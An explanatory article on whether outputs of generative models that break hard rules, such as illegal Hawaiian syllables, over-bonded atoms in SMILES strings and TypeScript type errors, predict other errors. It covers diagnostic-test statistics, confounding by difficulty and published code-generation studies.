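# Rule-breaking outputs as signals of unreliable AI generation

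## What makes an output impossible, and why might that matter?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples and then produces new material of the same kind, such as text, program code or descriptions of molecules. Its outputs contain errors, and finding one usually takes someone who knows the right answer or can work it out. Some errors are easier to find because they break a *hard constraint*, a rule that every correct output in the domain must satisfy, whatever the question was. An output, or part of one, that breaks such a rule is a *violation*. A small program can detect violations without the right answer, and a program that looks for them this way is a *validity check*.

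Validity checks are worth running for the errors they catch. They would be more useful if a violation were also a sign of other errors, in the same output or in others from the same model, but whether it is one is less obvious.

### Three impossible outputs

Suppose a model translates a sentence into Hawaiian and one of the words is *malok*. We can reject it without a dictionary because Hawaiian words cannot end in a consonant. Parker Jones (2017), in *Hawaiian*, a description of the language's sounds, gives the shape of a syllable as (C)V(V), meaning an optional consonant, a vowel, and an optional second vowel. In ordinary spelling, a program can check a word in a single pass by confirming that a vowel directly follows each of the eight consonants (h, k, l, m, n, p, w and the ʻokina, which marks a catch in the throat). This takes a laptop roughly a millionth of a second per word, and *malok*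 fails because no vowel follows the *k*. Borrowed words show how strong the rule is, because they tend to gain vowels until they fit. UNC's *SC3 hawaiian loanwords*, an exercise for linguistics students, has *kolepa* for "golf" and *kalikimaka* for "Christmas".

Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, where letters stand for atoms, neighbours in the string share a bond, and parentheses enclose branches. The string `CC(C)(C)C` is neopentane, whose central carbon is bonded to four other carbons. Adding another branch, as in `CC(C)(C)(C)C`, gives that carbon five bonds, but an ordinary neutral carbon can form only four. The usual checker, a free toolkit called RDKit, adds up the bonds at each atom as it reads a string. If the total exceeds what the element allows, RDKit returns an empty result and a message that the atom's valence, its number of bonds, is too high.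 In *How long does it take to do common tasks in the RDKit?*, Landrum (2025) reports that RDKit read 10,000 strings in 1.2 seconds.

The third case is a program that a model actually wrote. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) shows the open model CodeLlama 34B writing a function to decide whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model converted the text to a number, stored it as `num`, and then wrote `parseInt(num, 10)`. But `parseInt` extracts a number from text, and in TypeScript its first argument must be text. The type checker, the part of the compiler that checks whether a function accepts the kind of value it receives, rejects the call. This check takes more time than the other two, though not much. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) reports that building the entire VS Code editor takes 10.6 seconds, down from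 125.7 seconds with the previous version. A single short function takes a small fraction of that.

### An error, and perhaps evidence of others

Each of these violations is an error almost by definition, but a checker can mistake a legal output for a violation. Hawaiian has the word *Kristo*, "Christ", with two pairs of adjacent consonants. Parker Jones describes a way of placing such loanwords in an outer layer of the vocabulary, and a program that applied the plain syllable rule would wrongly reject them. A check that rejects some legal outputs is an *incomplete checker*. Even the four-bond rule has an exception in methanium, a charged and very unstable particle with five hydrogens around one carbon.

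Checkers can also be too lenient. *GEOM-Drugs Revisited* (2025) found that the code of MiDi, a molecule generator, mistakenly counted each bond in an aromatic ring as 1 instead of 1.5. The code's table of permitted bond totals let through neutral carbons with only three bonds. Other groups reused the code, which inflated the reported stability scores of several later models.

The TypeScript case is subtler. TypeScript adds stricter checks to JavaScript, which would convert the number to text and continue. So the call is an error in TypeScript, but it might have done no harm when the program ran.

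A separate claim is that a violation is evidence of *residual errors*, meaning errors other than the violation itself. This doesn't follow from any definition. Suppose a programmer repairs the call by converting `num` to text. The program now passes the type check, but it may still fail to recognise whole numbers correctly. If so, it is a *valid-but-wrong output*, one that passes the validity check but is incorrect. In Hawaiian, *aka* means "shadow" and *ʻaka* means "laugh", so a translation that mixes them up is also wrong, even though it contains no illegal syllable.

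Valid but wrong outputs can be very common. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could write SMILES strings for molecules described in words. About 90% of the strings were valid, but only 28% matched the intended molecule, so more than two thirds of the valid strings were wrong.

If a rule violation is only an error, the user can repair it or ask for another output and carry on. But if it is also evidence that the generation was unreliable, the output is still suspect after the violation has been repaired.

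### Why nothing in the process guarantees legality

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

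This procedure does not include the syllable rule, the four-bond rule or the type rules. Training on mostly legal examples lowers the probability of illegal continuations, often greatly, but Mündler and colleagues write that the process "does not provide any formal guarantees". They say a model may break a rule because it failed to learn a complicated one, because it learned an incomplete version of the rules of a less common language, or because it happened to sample an unlikely token.

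Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, proves that under certain conditions the probability of an invalid output cannot reach zero. Let *q* be the share of invalid outputs in some reference collection, such as the training text, and let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that collection to the model, a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities match it. If *q* is above zero and *D* is finite, the model's probability of producing something invalid is at least

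exp(−(*D* + *h*(*q*)) / *q*), where *h*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

If one text in a hundred is invalid, the bound is about 0.14% at a divergence of 0.01 and below one in 10<sup>45</sup> at a divergence of 1. It therefore shows that some risk remains but gives almost no indication of how large that risk is. The bound also applies only to the model, and Gutiérrez points out that a surrounding system can still reject or block invalid outputs.

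In *constrained decoding*, a program checks the candidate tokens at each step and blocks any that could not lead to a legal output. A finished output therefore cannot break the rules that the program enforces. In the `parseInt` case, Mündler and colleagues' version blocked the faulty call, and CodeLlama wrote `num.toString()` instead. Blocking a violation also removes any evidence it might have given that the generation was unreliable.

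### Kinds of constraint

Gutiérrez groups breaches of fact, logic, social norms and format together. This category is too broad if the aim is to find warning signs that are easy to check. He notes that some false claims are easy to detect because they break syntax, arithmetic or a formal specification, while others take essentially the same expertise to detect as producing the right answer. His model includes a term for blind spots, which are errors that a whole group of checkers misses. Adding more checkers of the same sort does not help catch them. In the GPT-4 molecule test, 72 of every 100 answers were wrong, and the validity check caught about ten of those, leaving the other 62 in its blind spot.

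Formal rules, such as a programming language's grammar and type rules or the use of parentheses in SMILES, are the most clear-cut constraints. People wrote these rules down, and a program can apply them exactly. Some are harder for models than others. In the TypeScript code that Mündler and colleagues studied, failed type checks made up 94% of compilation errors and syntax only 6%. Among the invalid molecule strings in the study by Tao and colleagues, about half had an extra opening or closing parenthesis, and about 22% had an atom with too many bonds. The Hawaiian syllable rule also belongs here, although linguists inferred it from how people speak.

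Under physical rules, two atoms cannot occupy the same space, and a bond between two given elements has a fairly fixed length. PoseBusters, a widely used set of checks, applies rules like these to predicted positions of a drug molecule inside a protein. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) lists one configuration with 22 tests, including a tolerance of 0.25 around the reference bounds for bond lengths and a limit of 0.25 ångström (a fortieth of a nanometre) on how far an aromatic ring may depart from flatness. "Impossible" here means implausible beyond a threshold that someone chose, so a ring that deviates by 0.26 ångström fails while one that deviates by 0.24 passes. A pass can also be uninformative, as with six of the 22 tests in that study, which succeeded automatically because the protein models contained no water or helper molecules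 to collide with. The thresholds can produce false alarms too. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) reports accurate structures that PoseBusters flagged for wrong distances and overlapping volumes, where the atoms were close together because of coordination with an ion.

Logical rules often apply to several answers at once. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will not. Either number could be right, but not both, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one. The classical way to show the fault is with a bet. If the model bets at its own probabilities, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the share rises, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Whoever sells the model both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Andrews and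 Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest guaranteed profit of this sort from a model's forecasts about stock returns, which they can do before the outcomes are known. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites audits in which the probabilities of an event and its opposite summed to anything between 0.71 and 1.42.

A more demanding logical rule is the law of total probability, which requires the chance of an event to equal the weighted average of its chances under each possible background condition. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models against this rule and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence was tied to particular questions and signaled error relative to the truth. However, a logical check does not show which of the conflicting numbers is wrong, and a forecaster who says 90% and 10% passes it whatever happens to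 the share price.

Registry checks look up whether something named in an output exists, such as a journal article in a bibliographic database or a software package in a public index. Unlike the other checks, they don't detect anything strictly impossible. Nothing in logic or physics prevents an article with that title from existing, the database may have a gap, and someone may later register a package name that is free today. In practice, though, the check works much like the others. A correct citation has to refer to something real, and the lookup takes one query and doesn't require knowing whether the source supports the sentence that cites it.

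### Shared cause or local slip

An illegal word and errors in the sentences around it may have a *shared cause*. A model trained on little Hawaiian may have learned the syllable rule badly, and if so, it has probably learned the vocabulary and grammar badly too. The same could hold for a molecule unlike any in the training data, or a software library that appeared after training ended. In such cases, unfamiliar input produces both the violation and the other errors, but the violation is easier to see. Replacing *malok* with a legal word would not fix the rest of the translation.

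The rival explanation is a *local slip*. Sampling involves chance, and a long output takes many draws. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being illegal, about one in a hundred 1,000-token outputs will contain a violation, however good the model is at the task. One of the failures that Tao and colleagues print fits this explanation very well. The description asked for tetralin, a molecule of two fused rings, with methyl groups at positions 1, 1 and 6. The model answered `CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2)(C)C)`, which is invalid because of the last parenthesis. Without that character, the string describes exactly the molecule in the question.

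A mistake can cause further errors because the model computes every later token from the text so far, including the mistake. A violation could therefore be linked to the errors after it even if they have no shared cause. Different violations, such as a stray parenthesis and a carbon atom with five bonds, could also have different causes.

If violations and residual errors mostly share causes, violations should be more common in outputs with residual errors than in outputs without them. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common they are. If violations are purely local slips, they should be equally common in both groups, at least among outputs of similar length, and the ratio should be close to one.

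## How can we measure what a violation reveals?

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 answers from a model by hand and find residual errors in 200 of them. A validity check then finds violations in 20 of those 200 answers and in 8 of the other 800.

| | Residual error | No residual error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| No violation | 180 | 792 | 972 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

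People who evaluate medical tests use the same four cells, with a disease in place of the residual error. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the standard definitions. *Sensitivity* is the share of answers with residual errors that contain a violation, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of answers without residual errors that contain one, here 8 of 800, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of answers with a violation that also have residual errors, here 20 of 28, or 71%. The *likelihood ratio* is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 10.

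Bayes' rule connects these numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds of a residual error after seeing a violation = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Before the check, the odds that an answer is bad are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A violation multiplies them by 10, which raises the odds to 2.5, a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71% again. For an answer that passes, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate), which is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. This lowers the odds to 0.227 and the probability from 20% to 18.5%. A violation is therefore strong evidence of other errors, but passing is only very weak evidence that there are none, since 180 of the 200 bad answers also pass.

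Precision also depends on how common errors are. Habibzadeh's example is a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of 10.3. In an 80-year-old man with a prior chance of cancer of 80%, a positive result raises it to about 98%. In a 25-year-old with a prior chance of 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%. Likewise, if a model makes residual errors in only 2% of its answers, a violation with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance of a residual error to 17%.

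The likelihood ratio carries over to new sets of prompts better than precision does, but not perfectly. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which tests gave more false alarms where the disease was more common, so a ratio measured on one set of prompts may be wrong for another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that a study cannot measure precision directly if it recruits patients and healthy controls separately. The same is true of a test set built so that half the answers are wrong, because the researchers have chosen the proportion themselves.

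### Why a useful flag can have a poor AUROC

AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random answer with a residual error as more suspect than a random answer without one, counting ties as half. For a yes-or-no signal, it equals (1 + sensitivity − false-alarm rate) / 2. In the example, AUROC is 0.545, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because 89% of such pairs are ties in which both answers pass or both fail.

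A violation can be strong evidence of a bad answer even when the AUROC is low, because the AUROC also depends on how common violations are. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio* (Chatterjee, Woodruff et al., 2021) compares two imaginary groups of patients. In one, half the patients have some feature, and its AUROC for predicting disease is 0.70. In the other, only 10 of 210 patients have the feature and 7 of those 10 are ill, so precision is again 70%, but the AUROC is 0.54 because the feature is rarer. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of disease with the feature by the odds without it, is 5.44 in both groups. Similarly, if only 10% of bad answers contain violations, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.55 even with no false alarms.

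The rarity of violations also makes the likelihood ratio hard to estimate precisely. With 20 violations among the bad answers and 8 among the good ones, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 4.5 to 22. A sample of 1,000 answers would be enough to distinguish this ratio from 1, but not to distinguish a ratio of 5 from one of 20.

### Keeping the violation out of the score

Benchmarks usually grade a program by running it against a set of tests. A program that does not compile cannot run, so it fails every test. Researchers who check whether compilation failures predict test failures will find a false-alarm rate of zero and an infinite likelihood ratio, even if the model's compilation errors are random typing slips. So only residual errors, meaning those the violation does not itself cause, can count as evidence of what the violation reveals.

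Pavlou and colleagues describe the medical version, *incorporation bias*, in which the test under study is part of the standard used to judge it. One study measured how well X-rays and CT scans detect blockages in shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. A shunt counted as blocked if surgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding.

Scoring errors can greatly exaggerate how well a format violation predicts a wrong answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), a reliability audit of small open models, reports such an error in its own scoring program. Five models were given multiple-choice questions and told to reason step by step, then put the letter of the answer on the last line. The program marked an answer correct only if the output, or its last line, began with the right letter. Most outputs began with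 a word such as "The" or "Let" and had the letter somewhere in a closing sentence. Average accuracy came out at 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Searching the same outputs for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised measured accuracy to 76%. Adding "Final answer:" to each output and having the model supply one letter raised it to 81%, close to the models' 80% average with other prompts. Under the original scoring, the bad format would have seemed an excellent predictor of wrong answers, although most of the answers were right.

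As that case suggests, we can get around the problem by repairing the violation and testing what remains. Deleting the stray parenthesis from the tetralin string leaves the right molecule, so that output had no residual error. Researchers have applied the same idea to programs that fail to compile. The repair has to be as small as possible, because a programmer who rewrites a faulty line may unknowingly correct a second mistake or add a new one, and either would distort the count.

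The alternative is to leave the violation alone and grade only the rest of the output. If a Hawaiian translation contains *malok*, reviewers can grade the other sentences. This suits long texts better than short programs, where one bad line can affect the whole program. According to *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), earlier studies have often found that false claims become more common towards the end of an output. Sentences that follow a violation should therefore be compared with sentences equally far into a clean output.

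Length can also create a link between violations and residual errors. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, counted claims that were false or that checkers could not verify. It divided responses from the model Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The share of responses with at least one such claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. The share of individual claims with a problem stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%, so longer responses went wrong more often because they made more claims. Local slips also become more likely with length, so violations and residual errors would appear together even if they were unrelated. Comparing errors per claim, or outputs of similar length, removes most of this effect.

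### Four levels of correlation

Violations and residual errors can be correlated at four levels, which matter for different decisions:

- **Across models:** models that break more rules also give worse answers. This would help someone choose a model.
- **Across inputs:** the prompts on which a model commits violations are also those on which it makes other errors. This would help someone decide which questions to give to an expert.
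- **Across repeated samples of one input:** when a model answers the same prompt many times, the answers with violations are wrong more often than the rest. This would help someone choose among the answers.
- **Within one output:** the rest of an output is worse when one part of it contains a violation. This matters to someone who has a single document and wants to know how much of it to believe.

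A correlation across questions does not imply a correlation among answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and a warning system gives all ten a confidence score of 1. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 when the twenty answers are pooled, but 0.5 for each question separately, because all ten answers to a question have the same score.

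Their experiments found a milder version of the same pattern. They tested four measures of how concentrated a model's token probabilities were, using five models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. Every measure was better at predicting which questions a model would tend to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. These are measures of confidence, not validity checks, but a validity check could have the same problem. Some error detectors give every answer to a question the same score. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) notes that their AUROC within a question is therefore always exactly 50%, whatever it is on pooled data.

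A correlation can even reverse between levels. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined whether the similarity between a model's representations of two African languages predicts how well a skill learned in one carries over to the other. The correlation was positive in each of three models, at 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51. Pooling the models' results changed it to −0.18, because the model with the highest average similarity score had the worst average performance. Violation rates could mislead in the same way if a model that writes long, ambitious programs fails more type checks than a weaker model that writes short ones.

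Models that rarely break the rules also differ in accuracy. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested how well models fill in a fixed template in JSON, a common data format. Among models that followed the template more than 97% of the time, the share of wrong values ranged from 17% to 31%.

Errors may not cluster within a single output. The 4,000 Arabic answers in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) contain 2,419 marked errors. Of the 1,789 answers with at least one error, 22% have more than one, compared with about 27% if the errors had been spread across the answers at random. Finding one error in an answer therefore did not make a second more likely, although annotators may have marked some neighbouring errors as one.

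This level also takes the most work to study, because a grade for the whole output is a poor substitute for grades of its parts. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, found a correlation of only −0.39 between overall accuracy ratings and the share of sections with errors. Most of the answers with the highest overall rating still had an error in at least one section.

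### When a violation only detects difficulty

Pooling easy and hard inputs is a tempting mistake. Suppose a model answers 900 easy questions, with violations in 1% of its answers and residual errors in 10%. It also answers 100 hard questions, with violations in 30% and residual errors in 60%. Within each group, a violation doesn't change the chance of a residual error.

| Questions | Answers | With violations | With residual errors | With both |
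|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 39 | 150 | 18.9 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would find residual errors in 18.9 of the 39 answers with violations (about 48%) and in 131.1 of the other 961 (about 14%). The likelihood ratio would be 5.3, but it is exactly 1 within both the easy and the hard questions, so a violation is evidence only that a question is hard.

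Statisticians have known about this for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) calls it Yule's Association Paradox, after George Udny Yule, and says it typically arises when two things have a common cause. For example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but the link disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

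Difficulty is a shared cause in this sense. A user who cannot tell hard questions from easy ones can take a violation as a sign that the question is probably hard, since 30 of the 39 violations came from hard questions. But the user would gain nothing by discarding the answer and asking the model again, because its answers to hard questions are wrong 60% of the time, with or without a violation. Asking an expert or a stronger model would be better.

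The invented numbers are plausible. *AgenticFinBench* tested 18 configurations of models and tools, and in each, the worst-affected tenth of questions accounted for between 38% and 93% of the unconfirmed claims.

Researchers can test whether a violation indicates more than a hard prompt by sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing how often answers with and without violations are wrong. Only prompts that produce both right and wrong answers are informative, and violations may be rare even on those, so the comparison can require a very large number of samples.

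### Outputs that disappear before scoring

Many evaluations discard any output that a program cannot read. In the first example, that could mean removing all 28 answers with violations. The error rate among the remaining 972 is 18.5%, compared with 20% overall, so the model would look slightly better than it is. More importantly, the table would lose its top row, and without that row nobody can work out what a violation reveals.

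Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit shows that the losses can vary widely. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. They then measured how well confidence matched accuracy, leaving out every reply without a readable number. For the model Mistral-7B, the share of readable replies ranged from 0.2% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the wording of the question. The average over 20 combinations was 66%, even though one wording produced almost no readable replies on three of the five datasets.

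The researchers excluded combinations with less than 80% readable replies from their averages, because the readable replies no longer represented the whole set. On the hardest dataset, moving this threshold to 70% or 90% changed the models' measured overconfidence by at most 0.02, so the choice of threshold mattered little there. However, up to a fifth of the replies in an included combination could still be unreadable, and this test does not show how those replies would have changed the results.

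In other studies, the choice of how to treat unreadable answers has changed the results. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) asked models to sort scanned documents into 16 categories. Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies for 2,771 of 38,377 documents, compared with 9 for gpt-oss-20b, and removing them raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models could report that someone had altered their internal computation. Dropping unreadable answers gave a score of +0.0039, where zero means chance, and treating them as no evidence of an alteration gave −0.1217.

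The usual alternative is to count every unreadable output as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that a model cannot improve its score by failing to answer difficult questions. This is sensible for an exam, but it brings back the built-in correlation. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) instead excludes unreadable answers, even though it attributes them to faults in the models, such as contradictory answers and endless repetition. Neither policy allows a fair test of whether violations predict residual errors.

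Dropping unreadable outputs is harmless only if they are wrong no more often than the others, which is what such a test is meant to find out. Pavlou and colleagues recommend giving unclear results their own row in the table. They also describe a cautious scoring rule that counts an unclear scan as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is well. In a pooled analysis of heart scans, this rule gave an AUROC of 0.93, while other ways of handling unclear scans gave 0.96 to 0.99. However, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite work showing that the cautious rule can produce substantial bias.

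When researchers can't recover missing answers, they can still test how much those answers might change a result. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages sway a model's yes-or-no judgments, could not read 7% of its responses, so it filled them in at both extremes to bound its main result. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) counted unreadable ratings as positive, then as negative, then dropped them. The estimated error rate moved by less than 2 percentage points for five of the seven models and by at most 6.1 points for the other two. With generated text, researchers can often do better, because the faulty output still exists and they can repair and grade it.

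## Do programs that fail to compile contain other mistakes?

A program that does not compile fails every test, so any other mistakes in it show up only after a repair. Mündler and colleagues repaired hundreds of such programs to show that enforcing type rules during generation produces more working code. We can also use their published totals to compare repaired programs with programs that compiled at the first attempt.

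### Repaired TypeScript programs

The experiment used six open models and two public collections of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, translated into TypeScript. Each exercise describes a function in words and comes with tests. Each model answered 159 HumanEval exercises four times and 384 MBPP exercises once, producing 1,020 programs. The researchers kept the programs that compiled. When a program failed to compile, the model generated a replacement with the type rules enforced.

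Since the programs that already compiled stayed the same, any increase in the number passing the tests must come from the replacements. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the number of HumanEval programs that failed to compile fell from 103 to 44, so the constraint repaired 59. The share of all 636 programs that passed the tests rose from 29.1% to 30.2%, an increase of seven programs. On MBPP, the constraint repaired 40 programs and eight more passed. Across both benchmarks, 15 of the 99 repaired programs (15%) passed, compared with 340 of the 850 programs (40%) that compiled without the constraint.

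The same arithmetic works for the other models. The likelihood ratio in the last column counts a failed test as a residual error and excludes programs that still did not compile on the second attempt.

| Model | Repaired programs that pass | Programs compiling at once that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 99 (15%) | 340 of 850 (40%) | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 28 of 97 (29%) | 423 of 854 (50%) | 2.2 |
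| Gemma 2 9B | 19 of 52 (37%) | 611 of 945 (65%) | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 21 of 34 (62%) | 689 of 962 (72%) | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17 of 26 (65%) | 713 of 985 (72%) | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15 of 21 (71%) | 799 of 984 (81%) | 1.7 |

Mündler and colleagues give the counts of repaired programs for Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B themselves, and they match.

Repaired programs did worse in all six models, but the gap was much wider in the three weaker ones. A plausible explanation is that a weak model's type errors often come from a poor grasp of the exercise or the language, which also causes other mistakes, while a strong model's are more often local slips. One published example looks like a slip. DeepSeek Coder wrote a correct loop to find a number's largest divisor but left out what to return if the loop found none. The compiler rejects this, and the constraint made the model add a final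 `return 1`.

The strong models had too few repaired programs to show a link. For Gemma 2 27B's repaired programs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 81%, which includes the 72% for its other programs. Pooling the three strong models gives 53 of 81 repaired programs (65%) against 2,201 of 2,931 others (75%), and chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The four attempts at each HumanEval exercise are also not independent, so the uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest. For the three weak models together, the totals are 62 of 248 repaired programs (25%) against 1,374 of 2,649 others (52%), a gap far too large to be chance.

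Difficulty could still explain this, if type errors are more common on hard exercises. The design makes that explanation hard to rule out, because the replacement is a new attempt at the exercise and need not keep the rest of the original program. Its pass rate may therefore depend more on the exercise than on the first answer. The published totals do not separate the results by exercise.

The constraint may also have damaged some programs. It covers only part of TypeScript, so it can block legal code, and it can push a model towards a continuation it would rarely choose. In one case it stopped CodeLlama from calling a nonexistent `.sort` function. The model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding function calls without finishing the program. Such damage would make type errors look like a stronger warning than they are.

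On the other hand, 211 of the 540 programs that failed to compile failed again at the second attempt, so they can't be tested. If they contained more mistakes than the repaired ones, the true link is stronger than the table suggests. For Qwen2.5 32B, counting all such programs as failures would lower the pass rate from 71% to 42%.

The result of a repair also depends on which model does it. In another part of the experiment, each model received all 292 HumanEval programs by the six models that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's messages. Qwen2.5 32B got 256 to compile, and 191 of those (75%) passed the tests. Gemma 2 2B got 98 to compile, and 34 of those (35%) passed. A strong model probably corrects other mistakes while fixing the compilation errors.

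### Invented library functions

Much generated code relies on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Models sometimes call functions that a library does not have, or pass real functions arguments those functions do not accept. For example, a model may pass a setting called `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, a tool for counting words that has no such setting. Python reports such a mistake only when it runs the faulty line, but static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find some of these mistakes earlier. Models also invent whole packages, which raises separate problems.

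Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested how many programs with invented features automatic checks can flag. They compared two Python type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, with grammar rules they generated from the libraries' documentation. They also asked a language model, o3-mini, whether each program would run. The programs came from six models, ranging from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4 and Claude 3, all now old. The three benchmarks were DS-1000, which covers seven data-science libraries, and the broader Odex and BigCodeBench. The ranges below show the share of programs with invented features that each method flagged, from the lowest of the six models to the highest.

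| Method | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar from documentation | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

A high detection rate doesn't mean that a warning predicts failure. On GPT-4's Odex answers, Pyright flagged 82% of the programs that failed when run, but it also flagged about 82% of those that ran without failing, a likelihood ratio of 1. The failure rate was therefore 43% both among flagged programs and overall. Miranda-Pena and colleagues note that many Odex functions return nothing, which the type checkers readily flag. On GPT-4's DS-1000 answers, the likelihood ratio was 3.3. These ratios measure only how well a warning predicts a crash, and the crash may be due to the same fault that Pyright found.

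The researchers also inspected 600 failures by hand to estimate the most that any static method could catch. They put the limit at 77% for DS-1000, 70.5% for Odex and 48.5% for BigCodeBench. In the DS-1000 sample, Mypy or Pyright flagged 57% of the programs, but only 38% for the right reason. In the Odex sample, the figures were 19% and 4%. No checker could have caught some of the failures, because the benchmark was at fault. Unclear instructions about inputs or outputs caused about a third of the apparent hallucinations in Odex and BigCodeBench.

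The repair results are more useful for studying residual errors. The researchers gave o3-mini each program that had failed when run, along with the error message, and then tested the new version. Programs that had run at first were left unchanged, so the TypeScript calculation works here too. On DS-1000, o3-mini got another 85 of GPT-4's 1,000 programs to run, but only 16 of the 85 (19%) gave correct results, compared with 62% of the programs that had run at first. The gap was similar for Claude 3 (17% against 58%) and GPT-3.5 (14% against 50%).

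The other benchmarks do not show the same pattern. For these three models on BigCodeBench, between 40% and 50% of the repaired programs were correct, compared with 51% to 58% of those that ran without repair. On Odex, GPT-4's repaired programs were *more* often correct than those that ran without repair, at 76% compared with 62%. Part of this must be due to the repairer, o3-mini, which can solve problems that the original model could not. Its effect is clear for Gemma 2 2B on BigCodeBench, where 37% of the repaired programs were correct, compared with only 20% of those that ran without repair.

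The causes of the crashes may explain some of the difference between benchmarks. In 57% of the DS-1000 failures examined by hand, a checker would have had to track how the data changed as the program ran. For instance, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object from averaging two. An error like this probably reflects a wrong assumption about the data, and o3-mini can stop the crash without correcting that assumption. A crash caused by an ambiguous instruction is much weaker evidence that the rest of the program is wrong.

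### Which compile errors point to more trouble?

If the cause of an error matters, some kinds of compile error should be better warnings than others. The largest collection of compile errors is in *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026). It covers 86,726 faulty programs, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 failed while running. Seven models wrote these programs in C, C++, Java or Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the programs by type of error, and its labels exactly matched human labels on 81% to 91% of a test sample, depending on the language and kind of error.

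Two mistakes accounted for most compile errors. One was a missing import, where the program used something from a library without the line that loads it. Missing imports made up 57% of compile errors in C++ and 36% in C, where even basic functions need such a line, but only 21% in Rust and 8% in Java. The other mistake was a type mismatch, which made up 43% of errors in both Java and Rust and about 20% in C and C++. Another 17% of Rust's errors were violations of its rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data. The other three languages don't have these rules.

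The types of compile error also varied widely between models. Missing imports made up 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's compile errors in C++, but only one of the 102 errors from GPT-oss-120B, a newer open model. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that some models may have trained on more contest submissions that leave out imports. If so, a missing import from Gemini 2.0 Flash may be a habit, and weak evidence of whether it understood the problem.

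In the same study, models also received the error message and tried again. The error disappeared in 80% of programs with missing imports, but only 12% of those programs then passed every test. Among programs that no longer had their original error, the pass rate was about 15% for missing imports, 12% for type mismatches, and 7% for undeclared variables, where a program uses a name it never defined. For every type of compile error, at least 80% of the programs that no longer had it still failed a test.

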